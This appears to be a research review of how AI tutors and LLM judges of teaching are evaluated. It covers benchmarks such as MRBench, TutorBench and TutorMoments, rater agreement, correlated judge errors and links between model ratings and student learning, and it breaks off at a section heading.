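Most published scores for AI tutors come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tutoring situations with a rule for scoring what a tutor does in each. Some benchmarks cover a single reply and others a whole conversation. Some researchers hired people to rate the tutors, while others had people write only the criteria, or the replies that the tutors' replies are compared with.

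### From a tutor's reply to a score

In *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024), raters judge whether a tutor's reply identifies the student's mistake, locates it, reveals the answer, gives correct guidance, makes the next step clear (called actionability), stays consistent with what the student said, encourages the student and sounds human. For the first criterion, the possible labels are "yes", "to some extent" and "no". In one example used to train raters, a student says that 5 times 6 is 50. The tutor replies that 5 times 10 is 50 and 5 times 6 is something else, then invites another try. The correct label is "yes". A tutor's score on each criterion is the percentage of its replies that got the desired label.

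The MRBench benchmark has 192 math dialogues that stop at a student's mistake or confusion. It also has 1,596 replies to these dialogues, from seven language models and from human tutors. Sixty dialogues come from Bridge, a collection of real online tutoring for elementary students. The other 132 come from MathDial, in which human tutors taught a language model that played the student.

Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*, describe a competition based on the same approach. They kept four of the criteria (identifying the mistake, locating it, guidance and actionability) and collected labels for about 4,000 replies. More than 50 teams then built software to predict the labels.

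Labels can be debatable, as in the dialogue that gave the teams the most trouble. Seven people share 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies, and the problem says each person gets the same number of each dessert. The student works out 6 cookies, 9 pieces of candy and 3 brownies per person, then objects that these numbers aren't equal. GPT-4 replied that the division was correct and that the problem didn't require equal numbers. Raters gave this reply a "no" on all four criteria. A human expert replied that the question was confusing and that the answer should be 18, and got a "yes" for locating the mistake. Kochmar and colleagues blame the ambiguous problem, but a teacher could reasonably prefer GPT-4's reply.

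*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) was designed to score new models without hiring raters each time. It has seven tasks, such as solving a problem or finding the first wrong step in a student's work. For tasks that involve writing the tutor's next reply, a small scoring model compares the reply with what a human teacher wrote at the same point. The tutor's score is the share of comparisons in which the scoring model prefers its reply. Macina and colleagues trained the scoring model to prefer questions and hints over giving away the answer. They checked it on pairs from Bridge in which an expert had rewritten a novice's reply, and it usually preferred the expert's version, though this is an easier test than choosing between two good replies.

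A tutor can score well on its replies without knowing the material. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters, given a simple instruction to act as an experienced math teacher, won 64 percent of its comparisons with teachers, which tied for the best result. The same model solved only 60 percent of the math problems, and it reached the correct answer only 13 percent of the time when the dialogue contained a student's wrong answer.

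*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues) has separate criteria for each of its 1,490 high school science, math and computing items. In one item, a student says that Arctic foxes turn white because the cold damages the pigment in their fur, and the tutor has to give a hint. The item's ten criteria include hinting that day length affects a hormone that regulates pigment, and not stating the full explanation. Critical criteria are worth 5 points and minor ones 1 point, while serious faults such as giving away the answer can subtract 5. The score is the total divided by the maximum possible.

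On the fox item, GPT-5 met seven of the ten criteria by asking several questions at once, about heat damage, molting, day length and hormones. ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI designed to teach in small steps, asked one question and met one criterion. The question pointed the student back toward temperature, the wrong cause, so it deserved a fairly low score. But even an excellent single question would have missed most of the criteria, because they cover the whole explanation. Srinivasa and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is unsuitable for partial replies, and they left study mode off the main leaderboard. Study mode scored 47 percent overall, compared with 55 percent for GPT-5.

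In December 2026, Meta's Muse Spark led Scale Labs' *TutorBench* leaderboard at 68.6 percent, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro at 56.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 55.7. The leaderboard did not include the newest models. Scale Labs wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro "fails nearly half of the essential tutoring criteria". That overstates what the score means, because the benchmark includes only items on which at least three of five leading models had scored below 50 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the five, so its own low scores helped determine which items were included.

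Whole conversations are harder to score, because each tutor leads the student somewhere different. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (Modi, Veerubhotla and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's LearnLM team had experts compare conversations in pairs. An educator played a student in one of 49 scenarios and talked to two models in turn without knowing which they were. About three other experts then read both conversations, rated each on 25 statements, such as whether the tutor gave away answers too quickly, and chose the better tutor. The 189 educators produced 1,333 pairs of conversations. Excluding ties, the experts preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro to each of the four competing models in 61 to 82 percent of pairs, depending on the competitor.

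The raters didn't know which model was Google's, but the team that developed the rubric had also helped train Gemini to teach. The rubric and the training probably reflect the same idea of good tutoring, which would favor Gemini even if the raters were impartial.

The educators who played students ranked Gemini equal with ChatGPT-4o on which tutor better helped them reach their learning goal, while the experts who read the transcripts preferred Gemini. Modi and colleagues suggest that students like immediate help even when it isn't good teaching. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was a bad tutor. Speed may also have mattered, because the role-players complained of waiting several minutes for a model whose description matches Gemini, while the experts reading finished transcripts didn't have to wait.

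### Who the raters were and how well they agreed

| Benchmark | Raters | Raters per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRBench | 4 people with postgraduate degrees in computer science | 2 for 40 of the 192 dialogues, 1 for the rest | Kappa of 0.71, averaged over eight criteria |
| BEA 2025 | The 6 organizers | 6 for a trial set of 83 replies | Kappa of 0.64, one figure for four criteria |
| TutorBench | 69 subject experts | 3 for 250 of the 1,490 items | 75% before correcting for chance |
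| LearnLM arena | 206 educators and pedagogy experts | About 3 per pair of conversations | Not among the published results |

MathTutorBench isn't in the table because nobody rated the models' replies. On TutorBench, a language model produces the published scores, and people rated only enough replies to check its judgments.

MRBench's raters did not need teaching experience. Maurya and colleagues argue that raters only need to understand middle school math and judge replies as potential users. That is probably true for deciding whether a reply contains the answer, but less so for deciding whether a hint suits the student. Agreement among the four raters doesn't show that teaching experience is unnecessary, since they could all overlook something a teacher would notice.

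The kappas for MRBench and BEA 2025, which correct for chance agreement, are respectable. The BEA kappa comes from before the organizers discussed their disagreements, so they may have agreed more on the remaining replies. The number of replies with a second rater is unclear, because Kochmar and colleagues report a kappa of 0.65 for 200 double-rated dialogues from the competition, but Maurya and colleagues report the same kappa for a pilot with only eight dialogues.

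TutorBench's 75 percent agreement is probably worse than the kappas, though it looks better. Two raters who pass similar shares of the criteria would agree at least half the time by chance, so 75 percent corresponds to a kappa of at most about 0.5. This is rather low, given that Srinivasa and colleagues classify 90 percent of the criteria as objective.

Raters may also recognize the tutors. Kochmar and colleagues shuffled the replies and removed the names, then asked teams to build programs that identify which of nine tutors wrote each reply. The best program was right 97 percent of the time, partly because each tutor wrote only one reply per dialogue. If human raters can sometimes do this too, they may favor particular tutors' styles, and rating more conversations would not remove that bias.

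A rubric can also fail because nearly everything gets top marks. Gai, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *ExplainRoute*, tested a programming tutor that asks students to explain a line of Java code. Three teaching assistants rated 200 replies on five criteria, from 1 to 5. Their composite scores had a kappa of only 0.32, which is usually called fair. (This version of kappa gives partial credit for scores that are close.)

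Agreement was much better on two of the criteria, at 0.71 for actionability and 0.57 for diagnosing what the student had misunderstood. On the other three (staying close to the code, not leaking the answer and following the assigned strategy), average scores were 4.8 to 4.9. The assistants gave identical scores on these 78 to 87 percent of the time, but that shows very little when almost every score is a 5. These three criteria also added almost no variation to the composite score.

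The assistants still scored replies 0.74 points higher when the tutor could see the student's explanation, so their scores could detect a large difference. But the scores could not distinguish an adaptive tutor, which chose its questioning strategy for each student, from two tutors that always used the same one. The adaptive tutor may be no better. But if it were slightly better on a criterion where all the tutors already score 4.9, the rubric left almost no room for a higher score. The assistants also saw a label giving each reply's condition, so they weren't fully blind.

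Gai and colleagues, unusually, report agreement separately for each criterion. We need separate kappas for criteria such as revealing the answer and quality of guidance to test the prediction that raters agree more about surface features than about judgment calls. The averages for MRBench and BEA 2025 combine the two kinds of criteria, and the ExplainRoute criterion closest to a surface feature, not leaking the answer, is at the ceiling. TutorBench labels its criteria as objective or subjective, so comparing agreement on the two groups would be a simple test, but Srinivasa and colleagues don't report agreement for each group.

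The BEA 2025 competition provides some indirect evidence that guidance is hard to judge. The share of replies rated as having at least some useful guidance fell from 77 percent in the development data to 67 percent in the test data, a bigger change than on any other criterion. Kochmar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of judging guidance, but the two sets also contained different dialogues, so the raters may not be responsible for the change. On the competition's main metric, the best programs also scored lower for guidance than for any other criterion.

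### When to help and when to hold back

Most of these rubrics reward tutors for holding back the answer, whether or not the student is ready to find it. *TutorMoments* (August 2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, instead tests whether a tutor can tell when to help. It uses 462 transcripts of real one-on-one math tutoring with American students in grades 2 to 7, most of them at schools with many low-income families. The sessions averaged 50 minutes. Twenty-seven experienced math teachers read the transcripts and marked more than 1,500 key moments when the tutor had to choose between making the problem easier (scaffolding) and pushing the student to think harder (rigor).

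To test a model, Ai2 cuts a transcript at one of these moments and has the model take over for five turns with a simulated student. In Ai2's illustration, a student has just explained that 4/4 means "four fourths". The human tutor stated the rule that a number over itself equals 1. A model instead asks the student to imagine a pizza cut into four pieces and say what all four make. A second language model then classifies what the tutor did, and the pipeline compares this with what the teachers said was needed at that moment.

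Several teachers labeled each moment, and the majority decided the label. This gives a clear answer key but hides how close each vote was. If two-thirds of all teachers would choose scaffolding at a particular moment, a random panel of three would still choose rigor about 26 percent of the time. At moments like this, a tutor could lose credit for a choice that another panel would have approved. Ai2 doesn't report how often the teachers disagreed, so readers can't tell how many labels might have been different with another panel.

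Ai2 scored the human tutors in the transcripts at the same moments.

| Measure | Human tutors' score |
|---|---|
| Gave support when the student needed it | 0.458 |
| Pushed for harder thinking when the student was ready | 0.182 |
| Avoided making the problem too easy | 0.496 |

Each score is the share of relevant moments that the tutor handled appropriately. Seven language models scored in roughly the same range when their instructions only told them to use what they knew about good tutoring. When the instructions explained the trade-off between scaffolding and rigor, every model's scores rose, and all were above the human scores.

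This does not show that the models tutor better than people, mainly because Ai2 asked the teachers to look for moments when the tutoring could have gone better. A human tutor who handled 80 of 100 decisions well would score only 16 out of 36, or 0.44, if the teachers picked out all 20 bad decisions but only 16 of the good ones. A model that handled 60 percent of all decisions well, regardless of how the human did on them, would score 0.60 on the same moments despite being the worse tutor. Ai2 makes the same point without the numbers, saying that its data concentrate on missed opportunities.

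The models had other advantages too, since they were told what the test was about, unlike the human tutors, and their student was simulated. Human tutors used a wider range of strategies and were much more likely to step back and let the student work alone. A text classifier might miss some of this, since a tutor who is waiting doesn't say much. The rigor scores deserve particular caution because Ai2 says its pipeline detects pushes for rigor less reliably than scaffolding, and the underlying annotations included only 260 rigor moments, compared with 738 for scaffolding.

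The comparison between models is fairer, because choosing moments where the human tutor made mistakes affects all of them equally. It shows that instructions matter a lot and that models still differ in how they apply them. But it covers only one subject and one tutoring program, and Ai2 cautions that the scores can't replace studies of what real students learn.

Other benchmarks rank people and models differently. In *MMTutorBench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), human experts averaged 5.85 out of 6 and the best model averaged 4.69. Its criteria came from how a teacher in a video had explained the next step, which probably favors people who teach in a similar way. On MRBench, expert human replies clearly identified the student's mistake 76 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for GPT-4. So whether models appear to have caught up with human tutors depends heavily on which tutoring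 moments and criteria the researchers chose.

### From one conversation to the next

Single replies are very noisy. The published MRBench percentages allow a rough estimate of the noise for one criterion, whether the tutor withheld the answer. Lasting differences between the seven models account for about 9 percent of the variance in the labels, so ranking the models on one reply each would have a reliability of about 0.09. Reliability would rise to 0.51 with ten replies each, and it is about 0.95 with all 192. This supports the prediction that a few conversations aren't enough, but it also shows that a benchmark of MRBench's size can rank tutors well on a simple criterion, at least when one of them is GPT-4, which gave away the answer almost half the time. Ranking tutors that are more alike would take more replies.

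High reliability on one set of dialogues doesn't guarantee the same ranking on another. Maurya and colleagues report separate results for each of the two sources of dialogues.

| Model | Withheld the answer: Bridge | Withheld the answer: MathDial | Made the next step clear: Bridge | Made the next step clear: MathDial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | 91% | 96% | 66% | 59% |
| Mistral | 78% | 90% | 59% | 75% |
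| Llama-3.1-405B | 62% | 89% | 62% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 88% | 52% | 39% |
| Phi3 | 43% | 88% | 29% | 4% |
| Gemini | 38% | 81% | 48% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | 26% | 66% | 64% | 39% |

(Two column headings seem to be swapped in the original breakdown. The actionability figures here are the ones that match the overall averages.)

All seven models withheld the answer more often on MathDial, presumably because its problems have several steps. With a one-step problem like 5 times 6, it is hard to give a hint that doesn't nearly reveal the answer. But the models rank in the same order on both sources, so a developer could use either one to find the model that gives away the fewest answers, though not to predict how often that model will give them away in a new setting.

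The actionability scores of GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B, however, are nearly equal on Bridge but 42 points apart on MathDial, far more than chance would explain. GPT-4 falls from second place on Bridge to sixth on MathDial. A school that tested both models only on simple arithmetic would miss this gap.

Longer conversations can also change the ranking. In MathTutorBench's shorter dialogues, Google's LearnLM-1.5-Pro and Llama-3.1-70B did almost equally well, winning 64 and 63 percent of comparisons with teachers. In the longer dialogues, LearnLM won 66 percent and Llama 49 percent. The models' instructions mattered even more. When Macina and colleagues replaced a simple instruction with a detailed one about asking guiding questions and not overwhelming the student, GPT-4o rose from 50 to 82 percent in the shorter dialogues and overtook LearnLM, which rose only to 68 percent.

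Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) found a much larger change in *SafeTutors*. Averaged over the models they tested, pedagogical failures rose from 17.7 percent in single exchanges to 77.8 percent in conversations with several turns. But they wrote these conversations so that the student gradually pushes the tutor toward bad teaching, so the rise reflects pressure as well as length. Ordinary students may push less hard, but a tutor that does well on single replies could easily give in to a persistent student, and most of the benchmarks described here would not detect this.

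### One impression or several

The third prediction was that scores on separate criteria would mostly reflect one general impression. Across MRBench's seven models, the scores for identifying the mistake correlate at about 0.94 with those for locating it and for giving guidance, so these three criteria provide little separate information about which model is better. But the correlation between identifying the mistake and withholding the answer is only 0.11. This figure is very uncertain with seven models, but GPT-4 was among the best at identifying mistakes and the worst at withholding the answer, so a high score on one criterion doesn't guarantee a high score on the other.

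Maurya and colleagues told their raters to treat the criteria as independent, which may have helped them score each one separately. High correlations between criteria don't prove that raters formed a general impression, since a tutor has to notice a mistake before it can say where the mistake is.

The LearnLM arena ratings seem to reflect one overall impression of the tutor more than separate judgments of its skills. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 82.0 and 84.4 percent on all five teaching principles in the rubric, from managing how much the student has to take in to stimulating curiosity. The same experts rated all 25 statements after reading a whole conversation, so someone who liked the tutor could easily have marked it high throughout, although it may also be equally good at all five.

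Scores on different criteria can also move in opposite directions. On MMTutorBench, between the second and third turns of a conversation, GPT-5's score for finding the key insight rose from 0.87 to 0.91, while its score for not running ahead with the solution fell from 0.18 to 0.09. A total score would have hidden most of this change. The evidence so far suggests that criteria about understanding the student's mistake largely measure the same thing, while criteria about restraint measure something else. If so, a tutoring benchmark could probably use fewer criteria but should report restraint separately.

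### The missing variance estimates

None of these benchmarks comes with the variance components that a generalizability study would provide. The MRBench calculation above separates the variance between models from all other variance, but cannot divide the rest among dialogues, raters and chance. MRBench has only one reply from each model to each dialogue, so a model that happened to give a bad reply looks the same as one that always struggles with that problem.

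In MRBench, differences in raters' harshness don't affect the ranking of tutors, because each rater scored every tutor's reply in each dialogue they rated. TutorBench's leaderboard gives a margin of error of about 1 point for each model, but this presumably reflects only the choice of test items. It would not include how much scores would change with a different judge or if a different expert wrote the criteria.

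Some of the necessary data already exist. For BEA 2025, six people rated the same 83 replies, which came from eight or nine tutors in each of ten dialogues. These 498 ratings per criterion are enough for a first estimate of all the main components except luck, though the estimate would be imprecise with so few dialogues. Kochmar and colleagues used the ratings only to calculate agreement. The LearnLM arena has 4,306 expert assessments of whole conversations, with several experts for each pair and several pairs for most scenarios. A reanalysis could show whether the next thousand assessments should cover more scenarios or involve more experts per conversation.

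## Language models as raters of teaching

A model judge can score a transcript in seconds, so a school or a developer could have many lessons scored by many raters, as reliable scores require. *I Code or AI Code* (Fong, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a pilot in which language models coded classroom recordings 18 times as efficiently as people, though the models only had to mark whether each behavior was present. Scores produced this quickly are useful if each one is about as good as a trained observer's, or if averaging many of them compensates for their errors.

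### Early automated scoring

*Automated Evaluation of Classroom Instructional Support with LLMs and BoWs* (Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch, 2023) estimated scores on the part of CLASS that covers how teachers build young children's thinking and language. Software transcribed the lesson, and the language model Llama 2 checked each of the teacher's utterances for signs of support, such as an open-ended question. A regression trained on observers' scores then turned the totals of these signs in a 15-minute session into a CLASS score. These scores correlated with human scores at up to 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.55 between two human observers. A program that only counted words did almost as well as the Llama 2 system.

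The same year, Wang and Demszky gave GPT-3.5 whole transcripts of elementary math lessons and asked it to score them. For instructional dialogue, the correlation between its scores and the observers' ranged from −0.05 to 0.07. The two studies covered different ages and subjects, and only the first system had learned from human scores. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap in results. Most model judges today work more like the second system, from a written prompt.

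### Sixteen models and a year of student learning

Both studies compared models' ratings only with observers' ratings, while Hardy and Kim also compared them with what students learned. Their transcripts came from the National Center for Teacher Effectiveness, which recorded about 350 fourth- and fifth-grade math teachers in four American districts over three years. Certified observers had scored the videos on CLASS and MQI, and the project had estimated each teacher's value-added from both a state test and its own test.

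Hardy and Kim had 16 language models score segments of these transcripts, with three kinds of prompt. One had only brief instructions, another called for step-by-step reasoning, and the third added details from the rubric. They collected 103,148 scores on seven criteria, or about 300 for each combination of model, prompt and criterion. Their main analysis uses four of the criteria.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ (tau), which is based on whether the model ranks each pair of lessons in the same order as the observers do, or as value-added does. If there are no ties, τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It is 1 if every pair matches, −1 if every pair is reversed, and 0 if half match. A τ of 0.12 means that 56 percent of pairs match and 44 percent don't. Because τ depends only on order, a judge's general harshness doesn't affect it.

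| Criterion | Instrument | Observers' τ with value-added | Models' average τ with value-added, after further adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior management | CLASS | 0.07 | −0.36 |
| Instructional dialogue | CLASS | 0.02 | −0.14 |
| Precise mathematical language | MQI | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| Remediation of student errors | MQI | 0.02 | −0.23 |

The signs in the last two columns are more comparable than the sizes, because the models' figures come from a supplementary analysis that adjusts value-added for many other factors, including the teacher's mathematical knowledge. The simpler main analysis also produced many negative values, such as about −0.15 for the typical model on remediation. So the lessons that models scored higher tended to come from teachers whose students learned slightly less.

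The models' scores agreed with one another much more than with the observers' scores. Two models scoring different criteria gave more similar scores than a model and an observer scoring the same criterion. The models seem to share a general impression of good teaching that differs from the one observers learn in training.

Choosing the model that best matches the observers would not reliably fix this, because models closer to the observers were not closer to student learning, and in many cases their scores had a more negative relationship with it. The scores of some smaller or older models tracked learning slightly better but matched the observers worse. Hardy and Kim read examples of these models' failures and concluded that the models were often not applying the rubric at all and had picked up on superficial features that happened to go with larger gains. Models that reason at length before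 answering did no better than similar models that don't.

Panels of models didn't help either. Hardy and Kim tried giving more weight to models that scored well on a test of teaching knowledge and, separately, keeping only the scores on which three models agreed. Both methods often made the relationship between scores and learning worse. For remediation, weighting changed the typical τ from about −0.15 to −0.28.

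Random error in ratings pulls negative correlations toward zero, just as it does positive ones (attenuation). If the models all tend to give higher ratings to teaching that produces smaller learning gains, averaging their ratings reduces the noise that partly hid this tendency, and the correlation becomes more negative.

### How the error divided

Hardy and Kim also put the models' scores and value-added on a common scale and squared the difference for each score. They then used generalizability theory to divide up the variation in these squared errors.

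| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Criterion | 8% |
| Model | 7% |
| Prompt | 2% |
| Transcript | 2% |
| Criterion with transcript | 4% |
| Model with criterion and transcript | 19% |
| Model with prompt and transcript | 14% |
| Other combinations | 11% |
| Residual | 24% |

(The shares are medians of separate estimates, so they don't add up to 100 percent.)

Hardy and Kim estimate that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounts for only 15 percent of the variation. In a related analysis with all seven criteria, they attribute up to 56 percent to all effects that involve a model or a prompt. The larger figure includes cases in which a model does badly on a particular transcript. Switching models would change many of those errors, but a developer could not predict which transcripts would be rated more accurately, and an improvement on one set of transcripts might not carry over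 to the next.

The observers' errors followed a different pattern. The criterion, alone or together with the transcript, accounted for 59 percent of the variation, and individual observers' leanings on particular criteria or segments accounted for about 17 percent. A researcher can respond to criterion-related errors by dropping criteria that don't track learning, but errors that depend on which model reads which transcript have no such simple remedy.

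This analysis used only three prompts and four criteria, so its estimates for both are very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the prompt's share runs from 0 to 58 percent. The study is therefore good evidence that these three prompts gave similar results, but weak evidence that no prompt could do better.

### Why ten judges can be worth fewer than two

Averaging works when raters make different mistakes. Suppose that each judge's error has variance V and that any two judges' errors correlate at c. The error in the average of k judges then has variance

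V × (1 + (k − 1)c) / k.

With n independent judges it would be V/n. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the panel is worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)c).

Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6, independent judges. As more judges are added, this number approaches 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 1.7 here.

| Correlation between errors | 3 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges | Unlimited judges |
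|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured c for nine models from seven companies. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had labeled each of the 1,000 items. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91 percent of the time.

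The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of items, and the best single model on 71.8 percent. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. A panel can still be sensible for someone who doesn't know which model is best, since the average model was right on only about 68 percent of items in the first dataset. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

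*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation, 0.21, among ten openly available models choosing the better of two chat replies. Together, the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors. Anand found that models from different families disagree more, which is a reason to mix families, but mixing them does not make the judges independent.

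These tasks aren't teaching, so c could be higher or lower for judges of tutoring. Measuring c also takes care, because errors are defined relative to a reference rating. If that rating came from a single teacher who got it wrong, every model that rated the reply correctly would appear to make the same mistake, and c would come out too high. Kohli largely avoided this problem by having 100 labels per item.

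A generalizability study with only language models as judges will not reveal errors that the models share, just as a study with only human observers could not reveal an impression that the observers share. Hardy and Kim first found that language models made scores more consistent, and only later found that the scores were misaligned with learning.

### How far the classroom result reaches

Value-added covers a year of teaching, while each transcript segment covers 15 minutes or less. No rater could predict a year's gains well from so little, and even the observers' τ was only 0.02 to 0.12. This mismatch should push the models' results toward zero, but it doesn't explain why they were negative.

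Chance might explain some of the negative results. With about 300 segments, it can easily move τ by 0.08 in either direction, and by more if several segments come from the same teacher. All 16 models rated the same segments and were compared with the same value-added estimates, so an unlucky sample would have made them all look bad. Because the models share their errors, their 16 negative results are much weaker evidence than 16 independent ones would be. However, the observers' scores were positively related to learning, which they might not have been if the sample were unrepresentative.

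The observers also watched video, while the models read text. A transcript records every time a teacher tells students to sit down, but not when a teacher settles the class with a look. This could matter a lot for behavior management, where the models did worst, but less for mathematical language. To check that the task was possible from text alone, Hardy and Kim reproduced earlier results from small models trained on the observers' scores.

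The prompts may also have limited the models' performance. They contained short definitions and no scored examples, whereas human observers train for days with definitions and scored examples. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of 65 studies, found stronger agreement with people when models had a detailed rubric and examples, though agreement varied greatly even within single studies. Better prompts might therefore bring the models' ratings closer to the observers', but in Hardy and Kim's data, ratings closer to the observers' didn't necessarily track student learning more closely.

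Finally, the study covers one subject in two grades, and all its models are at least a generation old. Newer models may judge lessons better. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison between model ratings and student learning on a second large set of lessons, so the negative relationship is best treated as a warning about model judges rather than a settled fact.

### Where model judges match people

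Some of these problems disappear when a model judges a tutor's short written reply, because the model sees everything a human rater would. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate 40 replies to elementary students' math mistakes on a scale from 0 to 10. Each reply also got ratings from six experienced tutors, who didn't know whether an expert, a novice or a language model had written it.

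| Criterion | Reliability of six tutors' average | GPT-4o's correlation with that average |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Caring | 0.78 to 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Sounds human | 0.58 to 0.64 | 0.60 |

The reliabilities imply that one tutor's usefulness ratings would correlate at only about 0.6 with the average ratings of six other tutors, so GPT-4o did about as well as an additional tutor would. On caring, it did much better than one tutor would. Because there were only 40 replies, GPT-4o's correlation for usefulness could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, but a judge this good could reasonably replace a single human rater for many purposes.

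GPT-4o's ratings matched the tutors' most closely on caring, which is probably the easiest criterion to judge from a reply's wording. Corrected for noise in the tutors' ratings, the correlation is about 0.97 for caring and 0.68 for usefulness. So GPT-4o's ratings reflected nearly the same standard of caring as the tutors', but a partly different standard of usefulness.

Surface signs of caring are also easy to add. In another part of the study, novice tutors wrote replies after reading tips that GPT-4o had extracted from expert tutoring. With the best set of tips, around 60 percent of replies opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try", compared with around 40 percent for a lower-scoring set. GPT-4o rated replies written with the best tips as more caring than replies written with advice from interviews with expert tutors, but not as significantly more useful. No students took part,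 so the study can't show whether students would learn more from the replies.

It can be hard to predict which aspects of classroom teaching a language model will score as people do. Fong and colleagues had GPT-5 score transcripts of 87 observations in Hong Kong kindergartens on all of CLASS. Its scores matched those of human raters better on emotional support and on one part of instructional support, the quality of feedback, than on classroom organization and the rest of instructional support. The researchers had expected the best match on instructional support, which consists mostly of talk. The recordings were unusually easy to transcribe, since the screening favored clear sound and a single teacher and removed 83 percent of the videos. Fong and colleagues recommend using such scores for preliminary screening and for teachers' own reflection.

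Thomas, Abijuru Kamikazi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to score real online math tutoring sessions led by 86 college students. The model first checked whether a session contained an opportunity for a particular move, such as reacting to a student's error, and then assessed whether the tutor had made it well. Separating these steps makes sense because a tutor whose student makes no errors shouldn't lose points for never responding to one.

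However, two researchers scored only 10 transcripts to check the model's scores. The model's kappa against their agreed scores ranged from 0 to 1 across the six moves. Some of the zeros arose because almost every transcript had the same correct label, which makes kappa nearly meaningless. With so few transcripts, one or two disagreements can also change kappa a lot.

Tutors who did better in training also did better in real sessions, with an effect size of 0.25 SD, which suggests that the scores reflect something real about the tutors. But Gemini also scored the written answers in the training, so part of the link could arise because Gemini scores some tutoring styles higher in both the training and the sessions. Written answers predicted the session scores better than multiple-choice answers did. This could be due to Gemini's scoring, or written answers may just be more like tutoring.

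### Trained scorers and their explanations

Training a model on human scores, as Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch did, doesn't always work. In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) trained eight small language models to predict the CLASS score for quality of feedback, using the same collection of math lessons as Hardy and Kim. They trained each model on 4,775 transcript segments and tested it on 1,230 others. They also prompted nine larger open models with examples, without training them.

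| Method | Average error on the 7-point scale |
|---|---|
| Same score for every segment | 0.96 |
| Best trained model | 0.96 |
| Best prompted model | 1.02 |
| Worst prompted model | 1.98 |

A program could achieve an average error of about one point without reading the transcripts, because observers gave 81 percent of segments a score from 3 to 5. The best trained model kept its error low by staying close to the middle of that range. Its scores had a standard deviation of 0.16 points, compared with 1.13 for the observers' scores. The best prompted model spread its scores more widely, which made it less accurate.

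Average error is a poor measure of whether a judge ranks lessons correctly. The other published figures, including the squared errors, imply a correlation with the observers' scores of only about 0.2 for the best trained model and about 0.1 for the best prompted model. Only one observer scored each segment, so noise in the human scores partly explains these low correlations. The prompted models were also compressed to run on local computers, which may have made them worse.

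If a judge could explain its scores, teachers and developers might be able to spot bad scores. Bueno and colleagues asked the prompted models to list the ten sentences that mattered most, deleted those sentences one at a time, and scored the transcript again. If the explanation is right, the score should change. Deleting all ten moved the score by an average of about 0.03 points for Mistral Small, the most accurate of the prompted models, and about 0.4 points for the largest Qwen model, whose explanations therefore did better on this test.

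For the trained models, Bueno and colleagues used SHAP, a method that calculates how much each sentence contributes to a score. The two methods had only one or two of their ten sentences in common. Removing the top sentence that SHAP had found in a trained model often shifted a prompted model's score noticeably too, while the sentences that prompted models listed had little effect on the trained ones. A reader should therefore treat a judge's stated reasons as a plausible commentary on the lesson, and test them by editing the transcript before relying on them as an account of the score. (Deleting sentences is an imperfect test, because a score may properly depend on the whole conversation.)

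### The human ratings that are still needed

When a model and a person disagree, the person may be wrong. *When Youth Enter The Chat* (2026) reports how well GPT-5.1 labeled students' talk, using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that accounts for both false alarms and missed cases. Correcting inconsistencies in the human labels raised the model's F1 for identifying questions by 0.23, and clearer definitions raised it for claims by 0.10. Low agreement can therefore mean that the rubric or the human labels need work. But researchers who recheck only the labels that the model disputed will overestimate its accuracy, because they will miss cases where both the model and the person were wrong. They should also recheck a random sample of the labels on which the two agreed.

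A developer can combine model and human ratings by having a model score everything and people score a random sample, then using the sample to correct the model's average bias. However, Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the scoring model is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human ratings needed by more than half. For a new tutor built on one of the strongest models, a team that would otherwise need 1,000 human ratings would still need at least 500.

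## Trials that measured what students learned from AI tutors

Stanford's AI Hub for Education counted 52 causal studies of AI in education in its November 2026 review, up from 20 in March. Five of the new studies tested tools for students in American schools, which no study in the March review had done. *StudentBench* is probably the most useful trial for evaluating rubrics, because it has both ratings and learning gains for the same AI tutors.

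### Twelve tutors, rated and tested

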